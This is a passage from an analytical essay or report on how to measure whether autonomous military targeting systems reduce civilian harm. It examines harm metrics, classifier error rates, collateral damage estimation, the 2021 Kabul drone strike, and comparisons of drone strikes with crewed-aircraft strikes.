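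The bias can also go against the system. A drone that circles after an attack may film the wounded as people carry them out, while the crew of a distant gun sees nothing. The drone's strikes would then look more harmful only because more of the harm was recorded.

By Khan and Gopal's figures, the coalition's count would have caught about one harmful strike in 31 in the areas they visited, if its overall rate applied there. If it had caught two in 31 for one kind of strike and one in 31 for another, the first would have looked twice as harmful even if the two were equally harmful. To rule out such a distortion, investigators would have to visit random samples of strikes made with and without the system, in similar places and after similar delays, without knowing which strikes had used it.

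## Which measure of harm should go down?

Even with a complete and accurate count of the dead, analysts could disagree about whether an autonomous targeting system had reduced civilian harm. An analyst who compared total deaths could reach the opposite conclusion from one who compared deaths per strike.

### Totals and rates

The number of civilians that a set of strikes kills is the product of three factors:

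total deaths = strikes × harmful-strike rate × deaths per harmful strike.

The harmful-strike rate is the share of strikes that kill or injure a civilian. Civilian deaths equal the number of strikes, times the harmful-strike rate, times the average number of civilian deaths per harmful strike. This equation is true by definition, but it is useful because a targeting system can change each factor separately. Better identification may lower the harmful-strike rate, smaller warheads may lower the deaths per harmful strike, and faster target-finding may raise the number of strikes.

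| | Human-directed strikes | Strikes with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful strikes | 10 | 15 |
| Civilian deaths | 30 | 45 |
| Targets destroyed | 60 | 240 |
| Fighters killed | 120 | 150 |
| Harmful-strike rate | 10% | 5% |
| Deaths per strike | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Deaths per harmful strike | 3 | 3 |
| Deaths per target destroyed | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Civilian deaths per fighter killed | 0.25 | 0.30 |

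The system triples the number of strikes and halves the share of strikes that harm civilians, so total civilian deaths rise by half. Civilian deaths per target destroyed fall by more than 60%, but civilian deaths per fighter killed go up because many of the system's targets are parked trucks and launchers with nobody in them.

Total deaths matter most to the people who live under the bombing, and the total is the only one of these measures that a force cannot lower by adding strikes. But the total also depends on how intense the fighting is, regardless of which system a force uses. A force can also lower its own total without saving anyone by leaving the riskiest attacks to an ally.

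A force can lower its rates of harm without harming fewer civilians. If the force in the first column carried out another 200 strikes, all on empty trenches, its harmful-strike rate would fall from 10% to 3.3% and its deaths per strike from 0.30 to 0.10. Deaths per strike also fall if a force records dozens of bombs on a compound as dozens of strikes rather than one.

The harmful-strike rate also doesn't measure how much harm a strike did. On 17 March 2017, US forces bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul, Iraq. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. That counts as one harmful strike, the same as a strike that breaks a passer-by's arm. Counting them equally makes changes easier to see, because a single disaster can't dominate the rate.

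Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, describe how their organisation, CNA, used the rate in this way, tracking it each month for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. In January 2011 the rates for several types of operation were getting worse. CNA alerted headquarters, which changed how the force operated, and the rates came down again. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that the rate also depends on the surroundings, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. This is a bigger problem when an analyst compares people with machines than when a force compares itself with its own recent past, because commanders may give the machines the easy targets.

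Dividing civilian deaths by fighters killed makes the result very sensitive to how reviewers classify the dead. If they relabel 10 of the 30 civilians in the first column as fighters, the ratio falls from 30/120 = 0.25 to 20/130 = 0.15, because each relabelled person moves from the top of the fraction to the bottom. The boat strikes of 2025 are an extreme case, since the ratio is zero under the Department of War's classification and undefined under The Intercept's, which counts no fighters among the dead. The measure also leaves out enemies who are defeated without being killed. For example, Lewis and Ilachinski report that one unit in Afghanistan stopped its raids and carried out a census with local forces, which also exposed fighters hiding in the population.

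Deaths per military objective is the measure closest to the reason for fighting. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Deptula says that strict rules early in the Afghan war led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. The question is fair, and counting deaths per strike can't account for it, but nobody can answer it because nobody knows what the Taliban would have done without him. In practice, staff would measure objectives by counting targets destroyed. They also choose what to list as a target, so a force could improve its score by listing every truck in a convoy separately.

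Per-strike measures leave out attacks that never happen. In 2010 the F-16 pilot Houston Cantwell was escorting a US convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from a town. He and his wingman could lawfully have bombed the buildings, but held off because they feared for the civilians nearby. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Cantwell's restraint may have saved many lives, but a record of his strikes that night would not include it.

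The strike claim is about an average over situations, so the measure that should fall is the number of civilians killed or injured per comparable situation in which a force considers an attack, including those in which it holds fire. For the war claim, the measure is the total number of civilians killed or injured. The other measures help explain why these two changed.

*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, by the law professor Peter Margulies, proposes benchmarks based on best practices, with quantitative measures as only one index among others. This is sensible for running a force, because commanders can correct a bad practice before it kills anyone. But good practice can be hard to recognise without counting casualties. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, civilian harm then rose overall, because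 soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

### What a classifier's scores can tell you

Developers can test a classifier's accuracy without using it in combat. Sensitivity is the share of fighters that the system flags, and specificity is the share of civilians that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are fighters, and it matters most when a flag can lead to an attack.

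Suppose a system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity scans a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged people are fighters, so the positive predictive value is 16%. The system makes mistakes about only 5% of civilians, but there are 99 civilians for every fighter. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population,

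positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

A developer who tests the same system on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would find a positive predictive value of 95%. The developer could honestly report that figure, even though about five in six of the people the system flags in the town would be civilians.

A stricter setting flags fewer civilians. If it lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 99.9%, the system flags 60 fighters and about 10 civilians, for a positive predictive value of 86%. It also misses many more fighters, so it looks worse to a commander who cares mainly about finding them.

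A human check can also help if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A reviewer with the original scores of 95% would approve about 90 of the 95 flagged fighters and 25 of the 495 flagged civilians, raising the positive predictive value from 16% to 78%. The gain would be much smaller if both made the same mistakes, for instance because both relied on the same blurred image of a man with a shovel.

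Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. In the town it is (95 + 9,405)/10,000 = 95%. A system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, so readers can learn little from an accuracy figure about who would be attacked. Lewis and Ilachinski mention a reported accuracy of 92% for Chinese software that identifies US military aircraft on runways. That figure doesn't show whether the software misses bombers or mistakes airliners for them.

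Even the positive predictive value covers only misidentification. Suppose a force attacks each flagged person separately, and every attack on a misidentified civilian hurts that civilian. Write *V* for the positive predictive value and *q* for the share of strikes on real fighters that also harm a bystander. Then

harmful-strike rate = (1 − *V*) + *V* × *q*.

With *V* at 95% and *q* at 20%, the rate is 5% + 19% = 24%. Eliminating every classification error would lower it to 20%, preventing only a sixth of the harmful strikes, because the rest come from collateral damage.

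### How analysts estimate collateral damage

Militaries have a separate method for forecasting harm to bystanders. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US version, though a later, classified edition has replaced it. The method has five levels. At each of the first four, analysts draw a danger zone around the target and look for civilian buildings or gathering places inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop.

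1. Analysts check that somebody has positively identified the target. The danger zone is wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory.
2. They redraw the zone for precision-guided weapons in general.
3. They redraw it for a particular warhead and fuse. Outside the zone, a standing, unprotected person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.
4. They assume that civilians are indoors, and that a bomb will explode underground or inside the target. The zone now extends only as far as the blast could damage nearby buildings.
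5. If there are still civilian buildings inside the zone, they estimate the casualties.

The last step uses a short formula for each building:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The casualty factor is 1.0 if a building reaches into the inner half of the zone and 0.25 if it reaches only the outer half. Suppose a block of flats has three floors of 2,000 square feet each and half of it lies in the zone, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet. With a factor of 1.0 and invented densities of 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day, the estimate is 12 casualties at night and 4.5 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 5.

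Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compared these numbers with a cut-off set for the campaign. With a cut-off of 5, the strike could go ahead only by day. A strike above the cut-off needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the decision. Defense Daily reported that the cut-off was removed from US doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

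The densities come from a table of building types, with norms for day and night in each region. Commanders may substitute better intelligence if they have it. But people don't keep to these norms in a war. A block of flats may be empty because everyone has fled, or it may hold five families in the basement. The method also leaves out passing cars and pedestrians that analysts cannot predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. Under the method's own guidance, its casualty estimates should never be presented as a precise "casualty count".

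The method also assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If analysts mistake a family's car on an empty road for an enemy vehicle, they may estimate zero civilian casualties, because they count the passengers as part of the target. According to a footnote in the Joint Staff's own document, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, which the method leaves out.

In the 2017 Mosul strike, planners skipped even an informal estimate just before the attack. The snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops nearby, and earlier surveillance had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be in the building. Bad weather had prevented video monitoring for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would not have approved the strike if he had known who was inside. An estimate might have prompted a closer look, but the formula would have used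 a number of residents from a table and would not have accounted for the planted explosives.

### Do the estimates match what happens?

An estimate is well calibrated if it is right on average over many strikes. For example, 100 strikes with an estimate of two deaths each should kill about 200 people in total. In 2010, a Joint Staff study called for checking the estimates against real-world data, according to Defense Daily. A 2018 study that Larry Lewis co-wrote found that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Lewis and Ilachinski made the same criticism in 2022. *Casualty Tracking and the Political Declaration on EWIPA* (2022), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, repeated the criticism and extended it to other NATO states. The estimates could be too low or too high. If they are too high, commanders are calling off strikes that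 would have been safe.

The Pentagon maintains that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Both sides could be right. Engineers can measure on a test range how far fragments fly, and the 2015 edition includes technical lessons from five campaigns. But to check whether the predicted number of people were in the building, somebody has to compare the estimates with investigations on the ground.

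The US plan for reducing civilian harm, published in August 2022, would have made this easier by creating a shared database of operations and the harm they caused. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the database was on course to open on 1 October 2025 until the Army stopped paying for it. Seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete in February 2025, but none was fully complete by the end of September 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

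In August, the Joint Staff (2026) issued a training syllabus that still lists the same series of instructions, tables of danger zones and a casualty worksheet. The current edition is classified, so officials may have calibrated the method without saying so. There appears to be no published comparison of estimated and actual deaths.

Software may at least improve the information about where people are. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a target for schools, hospitals and homes. It uses the official list of protected sites, which can be out of date, and any data the user adds, such as phone locations or recent photographs. Another tool marks people whom AI has detected near the target. These tools address a real weakness of the method, but the user chooses the search radius and the data, so a search that finds no civilians may have been too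 narrow. Palantir has demonstrated the software at an expo, but that doesn't show that it makes estimates more accurate.

### Why expected harm is no substitute for actual harm

Comparing collateral damage estimates instead of casualties would be a mistake, although every planned strike can have an estimate and nobody has to visit the site afterward. Even if the estimates were right on average, they would tend to understate the harm from approved strikes, because commanders approve strikes with low estimates and some estimates are low only because they are wrong.

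Suppose a commander reviews 200 proposed strikes. Half would kill four civilians each, and half would kill eight each. Every estimate of civilian deaths is off by four, too high as often as too low. The commander approves strikes with an estimate of five or less.

| Actual deaths if carried out | Estimate | Number of strikes | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 50 | No |
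| 8 | 4 | 50 | Yes |
| 8 | 12 | 50 | No |

Over all 200 proposals, the average estimate and the average true figure are both six. But the 100 approved strikes kill 600 civilians, an average of six each, when their estimates add up to 200, an average of two. A system that searched thousands of possible targets for the lowest estimates could widen the gap, because it would find more of the estimates that are too low.

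In most of the incidents CNA reviewed, nobody had expected civilian harm when deciding to attack. A system could therefore halve the total estimated civilian harm and leave most of the actual harm unchanged.

A limit on expected deaths also works as a permission. Israel reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under the higher limit, every strike could comply while many more civilians died. (The Israeli military says that its targeting decisions comply with the law of armed conflict.)

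### Injuries, homes, water and power

Most of these measures count only deaths. In the three Yemen strikes where the Department of War accepts that civilians died, the injured outnumbered the dead. Deaths also depend on medical care. If a hospital opens near the front, deaths per strike fall because more of the wounded survive, even though targeting hasn't changed. Counting injuries separately, by severity, would reveal this.

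Damage to buildings and services is harder to count. The Department of Defense's 2022 *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* introduced the idea of a "civilian environment", which includes the infrastructure and essential services that people depend on. It acknowledged that targeting staff had mostly analysed effects on the enemy. Lewis and Ilachinski found that strikes often fail to take account of electricity and water supplies, although damage to them can affect many people for a long time. The 2015 estimation method protects large canals but requires analysts to ignore irrigation ditches less than three metres wide, even though a farmer may lose a harvest if one is broken.

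Margulies cites two legal scholars who argue that the rule of proportionality covers damage of this kind if an attacker could foresee it, for instance when a bomb breaks a sewer under the target. States have also made a political commitment, under an international declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, to consider the indirect effects they can reasonably foresee and to collect and publish detailed data, as Article 36's *Tracking civilian harm from use of EWIPA* (2025) explains. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict suggests that AI could help by modelling how a weapon would damage infrastructure, given the local building materials and terrain.

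Suppose a system destroys an unstaffed pumping station at night and nobody is hurt. The strike lowers the harmful-strike rate, the deaths per strike and the deaths per target destroyed. If 20,000 people then have no running water for ten days, the strike has also caused 200,000 person-days without water. There is no agreed way to convert that number into deaths, so evaluators would have to report it separately.

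## How often, and why, do strikes directed by humans harm civilians?

Judging whether an autonomous targeting system would reduce civilian harm requires a record of how people perform. Strikes directed by humans have no single rate of civilian harm. In one year of the Afghan war, for example, attacks by US drones were about ten times as likely to harm civilians as attacks by crewed aircraft, though people controlled both. The causes of harm are better understood than the rates. CNA has examined about 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians, including in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Because the review covers only incidents that harmed civilians, it shows why strikes go wrong but not how often.

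### What goes wrong

About half of the incidents in Afghanistan were misidentifications, in which troops attacked civilians they had mistaken for targets. The rest were collateral damage. Before CNA's analysis, the US military had assumed that all the incidents were collateral damage. Lewis and Ilachinski say this assumption is why its attempts to reduce harm between 2006 and 2008 failed. They divide both causes into more specific ones, and a better classifier at the moment of attack would help with only some of these.

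| What goes wrong | Could a better classifier at the moment of attack prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Troops misread an object or a person's appearance | Often, if the image is clear |
| Troops misread behaviour | Seldom, because the classifier may describe the behaviour correctly |
| Troops attach good information to the wrong person or place | Seldom, because the error came earlier |
| Civilians are out of sight in a building or vehicle | No, unless another sensor can detect them |
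| Civilians enter the area just before impact | Sometimes, if the camera covers the area and there is time to stop |
| The weapon misses, or its effects spread further than expected | No |

In a 2018 paper for CNA, Lewis describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Good image recognition might well have distinguished a sickle from a rifle. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all such errors, because soldiers also misidentify each other, despite having strong reason to avoid it. Friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

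Behaviour is harder to judge than objects. In the first half of 2005, US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys, where soldiers fired at people and vehicles that seemed to threaten them. At checkpoints, many drivers had not noticed a soldier waving through the dust. Some mistook a green warning laser for a signal to go. A classifier would have correctly detected that the car was not stopping. Road signs and rumble strips address the problem better because they show the driver what to do.

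Misassociation means attaching correct information to the wrong person or place. For example, a drone crew may lose sight of a fighter's car behind a building and then follow a similar one. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that would detect the switch, but it would have to compare the cars throughout the pursuit, because the final image alone wouldn't show that the crew had followed a different car. Tracking software can't help if the planners have the wrong address. In January 2017, a strike intended for an Islamic State headquarters in East Mosul instead hit three civilian homes and killed 16 people, while three Islamic State buildings down the street were left untouched. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, describes this case and many others from Pentagon files that the New York Times obtained.

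The deadliest of these strikes hit Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. Every night for a month, about 200 villagers had walked to four houses on its outer edge to escape the fighting. In July 2016, US special operations forces took the houses for places where fighters were assembling, bombed them shortly before 3 a.m. and reported 85 fighters killed. Khan documented more than 120 dead civilians, while the military's investigation accepted at most 24. The roofs would have hidden the families from any camera, but recordings from earlier evenings might have shown them arriving, and residents said that drones had been overhead for weeks. At the sites that reporters visited, failure to detect civilians contributed to 37% of the cases the military had accepted and to nearly three-quarters of all deaths and injuries. Analysts sometimes watched as little as 11 seconds of video before deciding that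 an area was clear.

A classifier that warns operators automatically could help most when people walk or drive into the target area at the last moment. In more than half of the incidents that the military accepted, one or two civilians died because they entered the area when the weapon was already on its way. But operators often zoom in just before they fire, and software can't detect someone outside the picture. Forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before firing. Once the weapon is in the air, a warning is useful only if the crew can still steer it away.

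Some harm comes from procedures that troops follow correctly. Artillery crews aim their first rounds beyond the target, on the side away from their own troops, and then work back towards it. This protects the troops but may put the first shells on a residential street. Devitt (2022) uses the scholar Neta Crawford's term "systemic collateral damage" for harm that comes from rules, training and standard procedures rather than one person's lapse. Software that automated the same firing procedure would repeat the harm.

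How much harm a perfect classifier could prevent depends on how common misidentification is, and estimates vary widely. Khan's analysis covers 216 cases from Iraq and Syria in which the military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians. In the Pentagon's records, misidentification accounts for 4% of cases. At the sites that reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. CNA's figure for Afghanistan is about half. Depending on which figure is right, ending all misidentification would have prevented at most 4%, 17% or about 50% of harmful strikes. The lowest figure is the least credible, because a crew that mistakes civilians for fighters and kills them will report dead fighters. Lewis and a colleague had warned in 2018 that US reports would miss many such errors because the US lacked troops on the ground.

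### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr., who led US forces in the region, gave the official timeline in a briefing transcribed by CENTCOM (2021).

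- **The previous 36 hours**: more than 60 pieces of intelligence warned of imminent attacks. A white Corolla came up repeatedly.
- **8:52 a.m.**: a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Two men got out and collected a bag. As many as six drones were watching the compound, and crews began to follow the car.
- **9:35 a.m.**: the car reached an office of the charity Nutrition and Education International.
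- **2:00 to 3:47 p.m.**: back at the office, several men loaded the car with what analysts took for explosives.
- **4:51 p.m.**: the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport.
- **4:53 p.m.**: the missile hit.

Before the Kabul drone strike, US intelligence about the compound was apparently good, since militants fired rockets from it the next day. But the crews followed the wrong car from the start and mistook water containers for explosives. US forces never tracked the Corolla described in the reports, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no crime. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for existing beliefs. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone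 strike* (2021) quotes him calling it an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

A little arithmetic shows how eight hours of watching could make the analysts surer without telling them anything. An observation is evidence that a driver is a bomber only if bombers are more likely than other drivers to produce it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if he is a bomber ÷ chance if he is not).

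Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 of the cars leaving such a compound belongs to a bomber, so the odds are 1 to 19. One of these cars makes five ordinary stops. If an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to make them, each stop multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 5%. If the analysts wrongly judge each stop to be twice as likely for a bomber, they double the odds five times, to 32 to 19, which is a probability of 63%.

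Sharper image recognition would do little to change this result. Even if software had labelled every jug correctly, analysts would still have had to decide what the jugs held and why the men were moving them. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* describes analysts making the same mistake about a package, which they wrongly concluded held explosives.

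Software that detects civilians might have done more for the children. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the courtyard, but nobody noticed in time. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that such software would have sent an alert and paused the attack. Detection may have been harder than this implies, because CENTCOM described "a few partially obscured forms". A crew that still believed there was a bomb might also have fired anyway, or killed Ahmadi on the road later. The error about the car needed other remedies. Analysts routinely count visits to suspect buildings as evidence of a threat, but they have no equivalent process for counting visits to a charity as evidence against one. Said recommended a "red team", people whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

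A member of Project Maven, the US programme that began applying AI to drone video in 2017, made the much bigger claim that the ten Afghans would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). That is conceivable for the children but doubtful for Ahmadi. The claim also leaves out false alarms. If six drones had each filmed for eight hours and produced one false alert every ten minutes, the crews would have had to dismiss 6 × 8 × 6 = 288 false alerts.

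Said urged people not to generalise from a strike made under such pressure, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* finds that limit hard to accept. Khan's evidence supports that doubt. In the sample of sites that reporters visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. Near Raqqa in November 2016, a task force watched a walled compound, took white bags for ammonium nitrate and bombed what it thought was an explosives factory. Reviewers later found that six months of imagery indicated that it was a cotton gin.

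### How far the rates move without AI

In late 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan began to log every incident of civilian harm, at first to rebut accusations. In 2009, a team led by CNA searched the records for patterns, and commanders rewrote their rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it, and Lewis saw no sign that missions became less effective.

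Later changes were just as ordinary, and none needed a new weapon. Under a directive of July 2009, leaders had to limit air strikes on homes. Pilots took more care with buildings, but several strikes still hit gatherings in the open, so headquarters clarified the order. Some strikes began in self-defence and continued after the danger had passed, and under new guidance crews were to stop at that point. In other cases, a second strike on the same target hurt people who had come to help the wounded, because its collateral damage estimate was inadequate.

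The 20% figure is rough because CNA was judging changes it had helped to design, and no similar force kept the old rules for comparison. The enemy's tactics or the places where troops fought may also have changed in the same months, and such a confounder could explain the fall. Even so, a change of this size is large enough to ruin a before-and-after study of AI. A force that introduced a targeting system together with stricter rules could credit the system with a 20% improvement that came entirely from the rules.

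US drone strikes outside Afghanistan changed even more. In Pakistan, reported civilian deaths per strike fell from more than three under President Bush to less than one under President Obama, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing* estimates that civilians may have made up over 20% of those killed by US strikes from 2002 to 2012, and between 3.5% and 4.4% from 2013 to 2021. In 2013 Obama announced rules that required near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The timing makes the rules a plausible cause, but *Double Standards* (2021), a study of their effect in Pakistan, points out that it is hard to evaluate a policy by describing trends. Targets, intelligence and the number of strikes were also changing.

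Civilian harm from drones can also differ between neighbouring countries in the same year. Just Security noted that drones killed few if any civilians in Pakistan in 2013, while civilian deaths from drones in Afghanistan reportedly rose by 300%. These are total deaths, not deaths per strike, so part of the rise may reflect more strikes.

### Why drones did worse than crewed aircraft

The tenfold gap comes from a classified study by Lewis of air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to the study's public summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), drone strikes caused close to the same number of civilian casualties "per incident" as crewed aircraft. The summary also states that drone strikes were an order of magnitude more likely to cause civilian casualties "per engagement", which seems to conflict with the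 first finding.

Lewis later told the blog that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. The study therefore made two comparisons. The share of strikes that harmed civilians was about ten times higher for drones, but the number of casualties per harmful strike was about the same. The invented numbers below fit both findings.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
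|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 1,900 | 100 |
| Engagements that harm civilians (incidents) | 19 | 10 |
| Civilian casualties | 76 | 40 |
| Incidents per engagement | 1% | 10% |
| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
| Casualties per engagement | 0.04 | 0.40 |

In this example, crewed aircraft still cause more casualties in total because they carry out 95% of the attacks. The real proportion was similar, with drones accounting for only 5% or 6% of weapon releases. The Guardian therefore misread the study when it reported that drones "caused 10 times more civilian casualties". Defending drones by quoting only the casualties per incident would be just as misleading.

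Equipment is a poor explanation for the gap between drones and crewed aircraft, because drones carried precision weapons and good cameras and could watch a target for hours. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, then head of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, wrote that one reason was that drone operators and analysts had too little training in how to avoid harming civilians. The geographer Derek Gregory suspects that close-up video made drone crews feel involved in the fight and inclined them to see hostile intent in ordinary movements. Crewed aircraft also often attacked targets that drones had found. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew followed three vehicles, and helicopters then attacked them, killing between 15 and 21 civilians. A study that counts such an attack against the helicopters is comparing combinations of crews and equipment, not the aircraft alone.

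Differences in the missions may explain part of the gap. They could explain all of it only if some kinds of mission were at least ten times as dangerous to civilians as others. That is possible, since one aircraft may attack a ridge and another a village, but different aircraft would have to fly almost entirely different kinds of mission. The body of the study is classified, so outsiders can't check how it handled these differences. Lewis would not assume that the same ratio held elsewhere.

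### Testing people directly

Field records mix a person's judgement with intelligence, weapons and luck. Surveys and experiments can isolate the judgement, though usually in an artificial setting.

Arkin's main evidence was the Army's 2006 survey of roughly 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines in Iraq. It covered their attitudes and what they had done, but it doesn't show how often they misidentified people. Some may also have hidden their misconduct, even though the survey was anonymous. The survey supports Arkin's point that anger and contempt lead some troops to abuse civilians. It has little bearing on the honest mistakes in CNA's incidents, and CNA's list of causes leaves out deliberate attacks. A machine that never got angry could still make an honest mistake, such as following the wrong Corolla.

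Psychologists have measured the decision to shoot more directly. Joshua Correll and colleagues showed people photographs of men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, and gave them less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Police officers were faster and more accurate than members of the public. Both groups showed racial bias in how quickly they responded, but only the public set a lower threshold for shooting at Black men. Adam Biggs and colleagues found that practice in holding back a response reduced the number of civilians players shot in a simulated shooting game. Human performance in such tests depends on who takes them and how they have trained, so beating untrained volunteers would be an easy test for a machine. It would also test only the recognition of a visible object.

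There are no agreed correct answers against which to check judgements of proportionality. Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts how much civilian harm they would accept in the same hypothetical attacks, and the answers varied widely. An evaluator could measure whether a machine was more consistent than the experts, but not whether it was right more often. Better judgements of proportionality would also have made little difference to most of the incidents CNA reviewed, because nobody had expected civilian harm.

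York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent, cites Bloomberg's figures comparing image recognition by soldiers and Maven. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. The figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and current software may do much better. They also omit how often each would mistake a bus or a tractor for a tank, which matters most for civilians. Tanks are also easier to tell from civilian vehicles than fighters without uniforms are from civilians.

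Two seemingly contradictory reports of Maven's early performance on drone video can both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week into combat trials. Kraus, reviewing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Accurate software can be wrong in most of its detections when what it looks for is rare, which is also why most of the people flagged in the town of 10,000 were civilians. If one in ten pieces of video contains a person, software that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a person is in view, will be wrong in 69% of its detections. Such software can still be useful. During one raid, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

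### Which humans should the machine beat?

Suppose an autonomous system handles 1,000 situations and harms 85 civilians. The table compares this result with four alternatives. Its numbers are invented, except that the 20% fall from the first row to the second matches the one in Afghanistan.

| Alternative | Civilians harmed in the same 1,000 situations | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|
| An average unit | 100 | 15 fewer |
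| A unit that follows the best practised procedure | 80 | 5 more |
| That unit, aided by the same software | 70 | 15 more |
| No strike | 0 from the attack itself | 85 more |

Supporters usually compare the machine with ordinary soldiers, as Arkin does. This is fair if the force would otherwise keep conducting strikes the same way. But if rewriting the rules would reduce civilian harm by 20%, a commander should not credit a machine for reducing it by 15%. Comparing the machine with the best human procedure is fair only if a real unit has sustained that procedure in similar fighting. Units lose good habits when staff move on, and a machine might stay on a cautious setting for longer.

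Comparing the system with people who use the same software isolates the effect of removing the person. The software may account for all of an improvement over unaided troops, in which case autonomy has added nothing. But the aided unit must work at a realistic pace. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that adding large language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. A single team reviewing targets one after another around the clock would have 17 seconds for each at 5,000 a day, compared with 86 at 1,000. Kraus quotes an officer who described his approvals as "Accept. Accept. Accept." If people review targets like that, the figure in the third row of the table could easily be higher than 70.

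Not striking harms nobody directly, but a real attacker may go on to kill. Suppose a bomber would kill 100 civilians and a strike on the suspect's car would kill ten, whoever is driving. If *p* is the probability that he is a bomber and the strike would stop him, striking lowers the expected number of civilian deaths only if

*p* × 100 > 10,

so *p* must exceed 10%. At the 5% in the earlier example, holding fire is better, and at the analysts' mistaken 63% the strike looks clearly right. The inequality is no legal test, since the law does not allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian just because the numbers favour it. Holding fire also doesn't mean doing nothing. In Kabul, US forces had closed the airport gates to make an attack harder.

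In practice, a force without the system would often attack in some situations and hold fire in others. A commenter on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) made this point in response to the claim that drones kill fewer civilians than carpet-bombing, arguing that without drones, the United States might have left alone most of the places it struck with them and sent in special forces for a few important targets. If the harm is spread evenly over the 1,000 situations, an average unit that attacked in only 700 of them would harm 70 civilians, fewer than the system's 85. The system would reduce civilian harm only if that unit would otherwise have attacked in more than 85% of the situations.

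## What can tests before deployment show?

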